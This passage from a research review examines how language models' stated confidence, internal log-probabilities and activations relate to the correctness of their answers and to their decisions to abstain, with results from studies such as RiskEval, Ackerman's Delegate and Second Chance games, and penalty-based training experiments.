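These results could also occur if the model stored the answer's content at the line break and judged it later. To test this, the researchers copied line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. These shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings.

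The researchers also blocked attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt. When they stopped the last token from attending directly to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they stopped it from attending to the line break, about 21% changed. So the model retrieves something from the line break, but it must have other routes too, since most ratings stayed the same. The paper therefore calls stored evaluation the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

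The experiments are weaker evidence that a model evaluates an answer whenever it gives one. The prompt began by introducing a question and an answer the model had previously given, which may itself encourage evaluation. The paper points out that reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it, but this is true only if the preceding text is the same. The evidence was also weaker for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where swapping activations produced a trend that wasn't statistically significant.

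All of these experiments measured the model's stated confidence, so they show what causes it. The model had no decision to make, so the results can't show whether the stored evaluation also affects decisions to decline, retract or change an answer.

### Two measures with different content

The stored evaluation contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings, and adding the activations at the line break accounted for another 38 percentage points. The paper concludes that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question, as second-order accounts of confidence predict.

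The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Whatever extra information went into the ratings didn't make them a better guide to correctness.

In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found a similar separation on multiple-choice questions. Stated and log-probability confidence were weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention beyond what the other predicted. This held in all four models, both when the models chose freely whether to decline and when the prompt set a threshold.

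The team also used linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in log-probability confidence. Most of this information was specific to one measure. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence that log-probability confidence could not, and 45 points of the variation in log-probability confidence that stated confidence could not. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the probes explained almost none of the variation in either measure.

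Kumaran and colleagues infer that both measures partly reflect one richer representation of confidence. The probes show that the information is present before the answer, but not that the model uses it to produce a rating. In the trivia experiments, steering, patching and disrupting the activations at that point all left the ratings unchanged.

The type of question may explain part of this contrast. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model can assess every option before it picks one, but with a free answer it has nothing specific to assess until it has written the answer. In the trivia experiments, a probe explained only about 20% of the variation in ratings just before the answer and about 75% just after it. The ratings might draw on earlier activations when the options are visible, but the researchers ran those interventions only on free answers.

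### The decision–truth gap

Stated confidence may reflect something besides the evidence for an answer. In a June 2026 study, Kumaran tests whether a model's confidence ratings predict its later decisions better than they predict whether its answers are correct.

The task has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in that answer. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictional user, or abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". Kumaran then measures how well the first-phase rating predicts each outcome:

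$$\text{decision–truth gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means the rating predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table gives the AUROCs for four models on SimpleQA questions with four options. The models gave their answers, ratings and decisions without writing out any reasoning.

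| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Log-probability confidence, correctness | Log-probability confidence, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Kumaran also tested the models on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median gap was 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.02 for log-probability confidence. The pattern remained when he removed the warning to be careful from the second prompt.

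The two measures differ almost entirely in how well they predict correctness. Averaged over the eight combinations, the AUROC for correctness was 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.71 for log-probability confidence. For abstention, the averages were 0.74 and 0.73. Kumaran calls stated confidence a "behaviour-facing" signal, but it was usually little better than log-probabilities at predicting these models' decisions, and in GPT-4o it was worse.

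A model's stated confidence also depends on the format of the rating. Kumaran also asked for a number from 0 to 100, and on SimpleQA these numbers correlated with the ratings in words at only 0.36 to 0.51. Qwen's numbers predicted its decisions with an AUROC of 0.88, far better than its ratings in words. Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro were useless because almost 99% of them were 100.

### Two explanations for the gap

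Even when confidence ratings are honest estimates of correctness, they can predict a model's decisions better than they predict whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model rates half of its answers at 80% and half at 60%, and the ratings are perfectly calibrated. If it gives every answer rated 80% and abstains on every answer rated 60%, the ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

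Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, the rating is a noisy measure of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects a tendency to commit or abstain that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To choose between them, he uses log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence. He fits a straight line that predicts the rating from log-probability confidence, then subtracts the prediction:

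$$\text{residual} = \text{stated} - (a + b \times \text{log-probability confidence})$$

The residual is how much higher or lower the rating is than the evidence would suggest. He argues that if the rating contained only evidence and noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If it also contained a leaning towards committing to an answer, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

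The results fit the second account. The residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. The effect varied a lot. For abstention on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.77 in Gemma 4 and 0.54 in GPT-4o. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing stated confidence from log-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted both outcomes, with a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

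However, the test doesn't separate the two accounts as he describes them. In the first account, the model abstains when its rating is low, and the rating includes the noise, so the residual should predict abstention after all. If the evidence and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, and the model abstains on half of its answers, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5.

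The residual analysis is therefore good evidence against noise that enters only when the model writes its rating. But it can't rule out that the rating reflects a flawed estimate of correctness that the model also acts on. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can count as confidence, but he describes the state behind the rating as "commit-readiness". His data fit either description. Raising the penalty for a mistake could help distinguish them, because it should lower a model's readiness to commit without changing its estimate of whether the answer is right.

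In some cases, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, with lower residuals going with fewer errors. Kumaran takes this as further support, arguing that if the residual contained extra evidence about the truth, lower residuals should go with more errors. But this pattern can also arise because ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Among answers with the same top rating, the formula gives the lowest residuals to those with the highest log-probability confidence, which are the most likely to be right.

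Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro show the effect clearly. Nearly all were 100, and the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.22, close to one minus the 0.80 for log-probability confidence. The same effect probably contributes to the reversals seen when the model rated its confidence in words. It doesn't undermine the finding that residuals predict abstention, because bunching lowers that AUROC too.

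### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the task with four models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He added two harder datasets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions with free-form answers. When the models rated their answers and decided whether to commit, the prompts included the models' earlier reasoning.

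The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. In 13 of the 16, the ratings varied more with the later decision than with correctness. The median share of variation associated with the decision was 14% after accounting for correctness, compared with 5% for correctness.

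The residual analysis is less informative here because log-probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence in these models. By the end of its reasoning, a model often gives one answer a probability close to 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and measuring the probabilities at that point. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven combinations where he could compare them. The gap therefore also appears in reasoning models, but these results give little evidence about which account explains it.

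Some of these ratings also predicted correctness fairly well. GPT-oss-120B's ratings on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.78 for correctness, although they predicted the model's decisions better, with an AUROC of 0.96.

### A shared state

Kumaran argues that a model's confidence rating and its decision whether to abstain both reflect an internal state that forms just after the answer. He rejects the idea that a low rating itself makes the model abstain, and the experiment's design rules it out, because the prompt for the decision doesn't include the rating.

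Gemma 4's activations at that point contain information about the later decision that none of the confidence measures captures. The main evidence is that a probe on these activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while stated confidence in both formats and log-probability confidence together reached about 0.82. Most of this information seems to appear only once the model has an answer, because a probe at the end of the question, before the options, reached 0.68.

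In the steering experiment on Gemma 4, the directions specific to stated confidence and to log-probability confidence each changed how often the model abstained. This adds causal evidence that the decision to abstain is sensitive to both, so neither measure alone identifies the state that governs it.

But the experiment doesn't trace the whole path from the shared state to the decision. Kumaran took the directions from just after the answer and added them at the end of the later prompt. This shows that a direction can influence the decision when added there, but not that the model normally carries the same information from one place to the other.

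The evidence about the rating and the evidence about the decision also come from different models. The swap and patching experiments, which show that the state after the answer affects the rating, used Gemma 3 but not Gemma 4. Kumaran steered the decision only in Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the directions for stated and log-probability confidence were too similar to separate (cosine similarity of about 0.80). A more direct test would change the state just after the answer in one model, then measure both the rating and the decision. If both moved together, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared state.

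In an ordinary conversation, a confidence rating might still influence what the model does next. Once a model has written that it is 90% sure, those words are part of its prompt, and models are more likely to keep an answer when the prompt shows it as their own. Kumaran's task was designed to keep the rating out of the decision, so it can't show whether the rating has this influence.

### What a rating tells the user

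GPT-4o's stated confidence helps only a little in judging whether to believe its answers on SimpleQA, where it got 64% of the questions right. Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.58, so if we sort the answers by it, the top half should be about 69% accurate and the bottom half about 58%. Log-probability confidence has an AUROC of 0.74, which should give about 80% and 48%. These estimates assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

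A high confidence rating is better evidence that the model would stand by its answer, given the chance to withdraw it, than that the answer is right. Ratings may therefore be useful for predicting how a system will behave, but they can be a poor check on its answers. Gemma 4's ratings predicted well whether it would abstain, but it abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so whether it abstained was almost no guide to whether it was right. Recalibrating the ratings wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it would leave the answers ranked in the same order.

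*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, are asked for their confidence as a percentage, they give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their internal signals still carry information about correctness, so the paper describes the problem as a failure to transmit that information. Because the ratings hardly vary, they can't track readiness to commit either, so Kumaran's account doesn't apply to these models.

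Ratings can still be useful, but how useful depends heavily on the questions. Gemma 3 27B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 on free-answer trivia but only 0.56 on SimpleQA. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using ratings to rank or weight answers only after checking, on separate questions, that they rise with correctness or with internal confidence. If log-probabilities are available, it suggests flagging the answer or sampling more answers when a high rating comes with a low probability. It also warns that changing a prompt's tone can raise ratings without making them more informative, so a check done with one prompt may not hold for another.

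## Whether choices follow confidence when errors cost more

If a model weighs its confidence against the penalty for a mistake, it should act more cautiously at the same confidence when the penalty is larger. Researchers can test this by stating a scoring rule in the prompt and varying the penalty for a wrong answer, without intervening on the model's activations.

### When an answer is worth the risk

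Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining earns nothing. A model that answers with confidence *c* can expect to score

$$c - \lambda(1-c) = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

This is above zero only if

$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 83% at 5 points, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. A model with 67% confidence should answer at a penalty of 1, because it gains 0.34 points on average. At a penalty of 10 it should decline, because answering loses 2.63 points on average (0.67 − 10 × 0.33).

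These figures assume the confidence is accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, points out that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of success. If the model is actually right only 20% of the time, answering at a penalty of 10 loses 7.8 points on average.

### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval around this threshold. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they told the model the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence rating. The model could reply "ABSTAIN" instead. They did not mention the threshold in the prompt, but applied it afterwards to the model's own ratings.

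The share of questions that the models declined hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose, and their average stated confidence stayed flat. In a second version, the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the optimal rule applied to the model's own rating. Utility is the average score per question divided by 1 + λ, so at a penalty of 10, a utility of −0.537 means an average loss of 5.9 points per question. The last column shows what each model would have scored if an outside rule had applied the threshold to its ratings.

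| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Utility, model's own choices | Utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
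| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3 Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

A model that answers every question is consistent with its policy whenever its confidence rating is above the threshold, so overrating its confidence improves its policy consistency score. On GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick reached 99% consistency at high penalties, but its average rating was 99.9%, so this result is little evidence of whether it used those ratings.

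The outside rule improved every model's utility, but declining every question would have scored zero, which is better than all ten results in the table. Much of the gain therefore came from making the models decline more often, and their confidence ratings were still far too high. The ratings were slightly more useful on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 and above, the rule raised GPT-5 mini's utility from −0.181 to 0.007 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.063 to 0.007, just above the score for always declining. On GSM8K, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's utility because the model was usually right but gave its answers a confidence of only 81%.

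Stated confidence may reflect an estimate of correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer. The flat ratings don't show which, because the models stayed just as willing to answer, so both accounts predict flat ratings.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar result to RiskEval. The study tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

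### Using confidence with the wrong threshold

A model's choices can depend on its confidence even if it declines equally often at every penalty. For example, a model might decline whenever its confidence is below 20%, whatever the penalty. Its confidence would determine every choice, but raising the penalty wouldn't change those choices. Another model might respond to the penalty without using its confidence, by declining 10% of questions at a low penalty and 60% at a high one but picking them at random.

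To behave sensibly, a model must use its confidence and set its threshold for declining in roughly the right place. RiskEval mainly tests where the threshold is set. If a model declines almost nothing, there are too few refusals to show whether it was less confident when it declined. The steering experiments on Gemma instead tested whether changing an internal state related to confidence changes how often the model declines, and a model could pass that test but fail RiskEval.

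### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested whether models use their confidence, without asking them to rate it. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. The model should answer only when its confidence is higher than that accuracy. A more accurate teammate therefore raises the confidence needed to answer, much as a larger penalty for errors does.

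Unlike the models in RiskEval, nearly all of these models adjusted their choices, delegating more when the teammate was more accurate. But they often set the threshold for delegating in the wrong place, and some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all, while xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating.

A model might delegate the right questions just because they look hard, without estimating its own chance of answering correctly. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for the type of answer or human ratings of difficulty where the dataset had them. For models that return token probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for its answer.

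With these controls, whether a model had answered a question correctly in an earlier test still predicted its choice, but weakly. The partial correlation, which has a maximum of 1, never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Entropy in the earlier test was a better predictor, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

The surface cues often predicted the choice at least as well. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

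Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than its better member did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. The newer Claude Opus 4.1 did less well. When the prompt allowed explanations, Opus 4.1 gave its own earlier score as 22% in one reply and 64% in another, though nobody had told it the score.

One objection is that models' choices are linked to their earlier uncertainty only because an answer and the option to decline compete for the same probability. In one check, Ackerman had a few models choose only between answering and delegating, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The link was weaker but generally remained, so this competition can't explain all of it.

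### The Second Chance Game

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model's first answer is hidden from it, and the model is told that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral message, but this doesn't show that they could identify their earlier answers.

Ackerman considered three cruder strategies. If a model picked at random, its accuracy on questions it had first got wrong would be no better than chance. If it picked an option it rated implausible, it would not favour its original second choice. If it became noisier, its probabilities would be more evenly spread. He could run these checks on 12 models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately.

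| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Passed every check | Passed every check |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Passed every check | No rise in changes |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Noise possible | Noise possible |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No rise in changes | Noise possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, reasoning | Second choice not favoured | Second choice not favoured |
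| DeepSeek Chat | No rise in changes | Second choice not favoured |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No rise in changes | No rise in changes |

Ackerman interprets the GPT models' results as evidence that they can anticipate their own answers. The models could have produced these results without estimating how likely those answers were to be right. The word "incorrect" might reduce a model's preference for whichever option it currently favours. The model would then switch to its second choice, and would do so more often when it had only slightly preferred the first. This fits Ackerman's finding that the models changed their uncertain answers more often.

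The game can't show whether models weigh confidence against penalties for errors, because the instruction is always to change the answer. Adding the same penalty for every wrong answer to an ordinary change-of-mind experiment wouldn't help either, because the answer more likely to be right would be the better choice whatever the penalty. The penalty would have to differ between wrongly keeping an answer and wrongly switching. Suppose there are two options, a right answer earns 1 point, wrongly keeping the first answer loses nothing and wrongly switching loses 2 points. If the model's confidence in its first answer is *c*, keeping scores *c* on average and switching scores (1 − *c*) − 2*c*, so the model should switch only if *c* is below 25%. If its switching threshold moved as the penalties changed, that would be good evidence that it weighs confidence against penalties when it changes its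 mind.

### Penalties and stated thresholds

Models seem to adjust their behaviour more when the prompt states the confidence threshold itself. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, models declined more questions as the instructed threshold rose, though they followed it loosely. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA questions with a stated threshold *t* and offered *t* points for declining, which is equivalent to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The models declined more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

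One explanation for the difference is that a penalty leaves the model to work out the threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to combine it with answering the question and judging its own chances. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that six older models had trouble combining these steps. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, whatever the model's confidence. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

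Wu and colleagues also split the task into separate prompts for answering, rating confidence and weighing the payoffs. With a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. Splitting the task lowered average scores when the payoffs favoured guessing, so some of the improvement probably came from a general increase in refusals.

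The newest test shows that stating a threshold doesn't always make a model's choices follow its confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used prompts like those of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 5.5 percentage points. In the worst case, a model switched back and forth between answering and declining on 40% of the questions as the threshold rose, which can't happen if it compares a fixed confidence with the threshold.

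Wording had a far larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average, but 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still made almost no difference (−0.8 points). A model can therefore decline often without following the threshold. RiskEval's request for the model's "best answer" may also partly explain its low rates of declining, though wording alone wouldn't explain why they stayed flat.

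Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate their confidence. On a scale where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. They scored higher, at 0.18, when the prompt left out the question and the answer, which resembles the gambling result. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold made only about a 3-point difference to how often they declined.

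The choice of confidence measure explains less. RiskEval uses stated ratings, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal confidence may fit its decisions better. Using internal confidence could change the figures for policy consistency, but it can't easily explain why the models hardly responded to the penalty. A higher penalty raises the confidence threshold for answering, which should exclude more answers under any measure unless the model is almost certain of everything, and such certainty would be badly misplaced on Humanity's Last Exam.

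Differences between models probably matter more. Kalai and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies, while RiskEval included several small or inexpensive ones. But Mohamadi and colleagues found little response to penalties in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so model size can't fully explain the difference in results. The frontier models in RiskEval and Kalai and colleagues' study date from 2025, and Moon tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. More recent frontier models might do better.

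Training may also have given models a habit of answering. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make the same point about most benchmarks. Such a habit would fit the RiskEval results and the OpenAI models' reluctance to delegate, but not the effect of Moon's extra line or GPT-4o's behaviour under instructed thresholds. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to decline only if its confidence was below 10%. With four options, its preferred answer should always have had a probability of at least about 25%.

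Mohamadi and colleagues tested the training explanation by training Qwen3.5 4B on mathematics problems with a penalty for wrong answers, using a separate copy for each penalty size. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and increased the share of problems declined from almost nothing to 34%. Accuracy on the problems answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, so the more cautious copies were more likely to decline problems they would have got wrong.

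They also trained a single copy on all the penalties, stating the current one in each prompt. It declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the same range. So training taught separate copies to be suitably cautious at a fixed penalty, but barely taught the single copy to adjust its caution to the penalty in the prompt.
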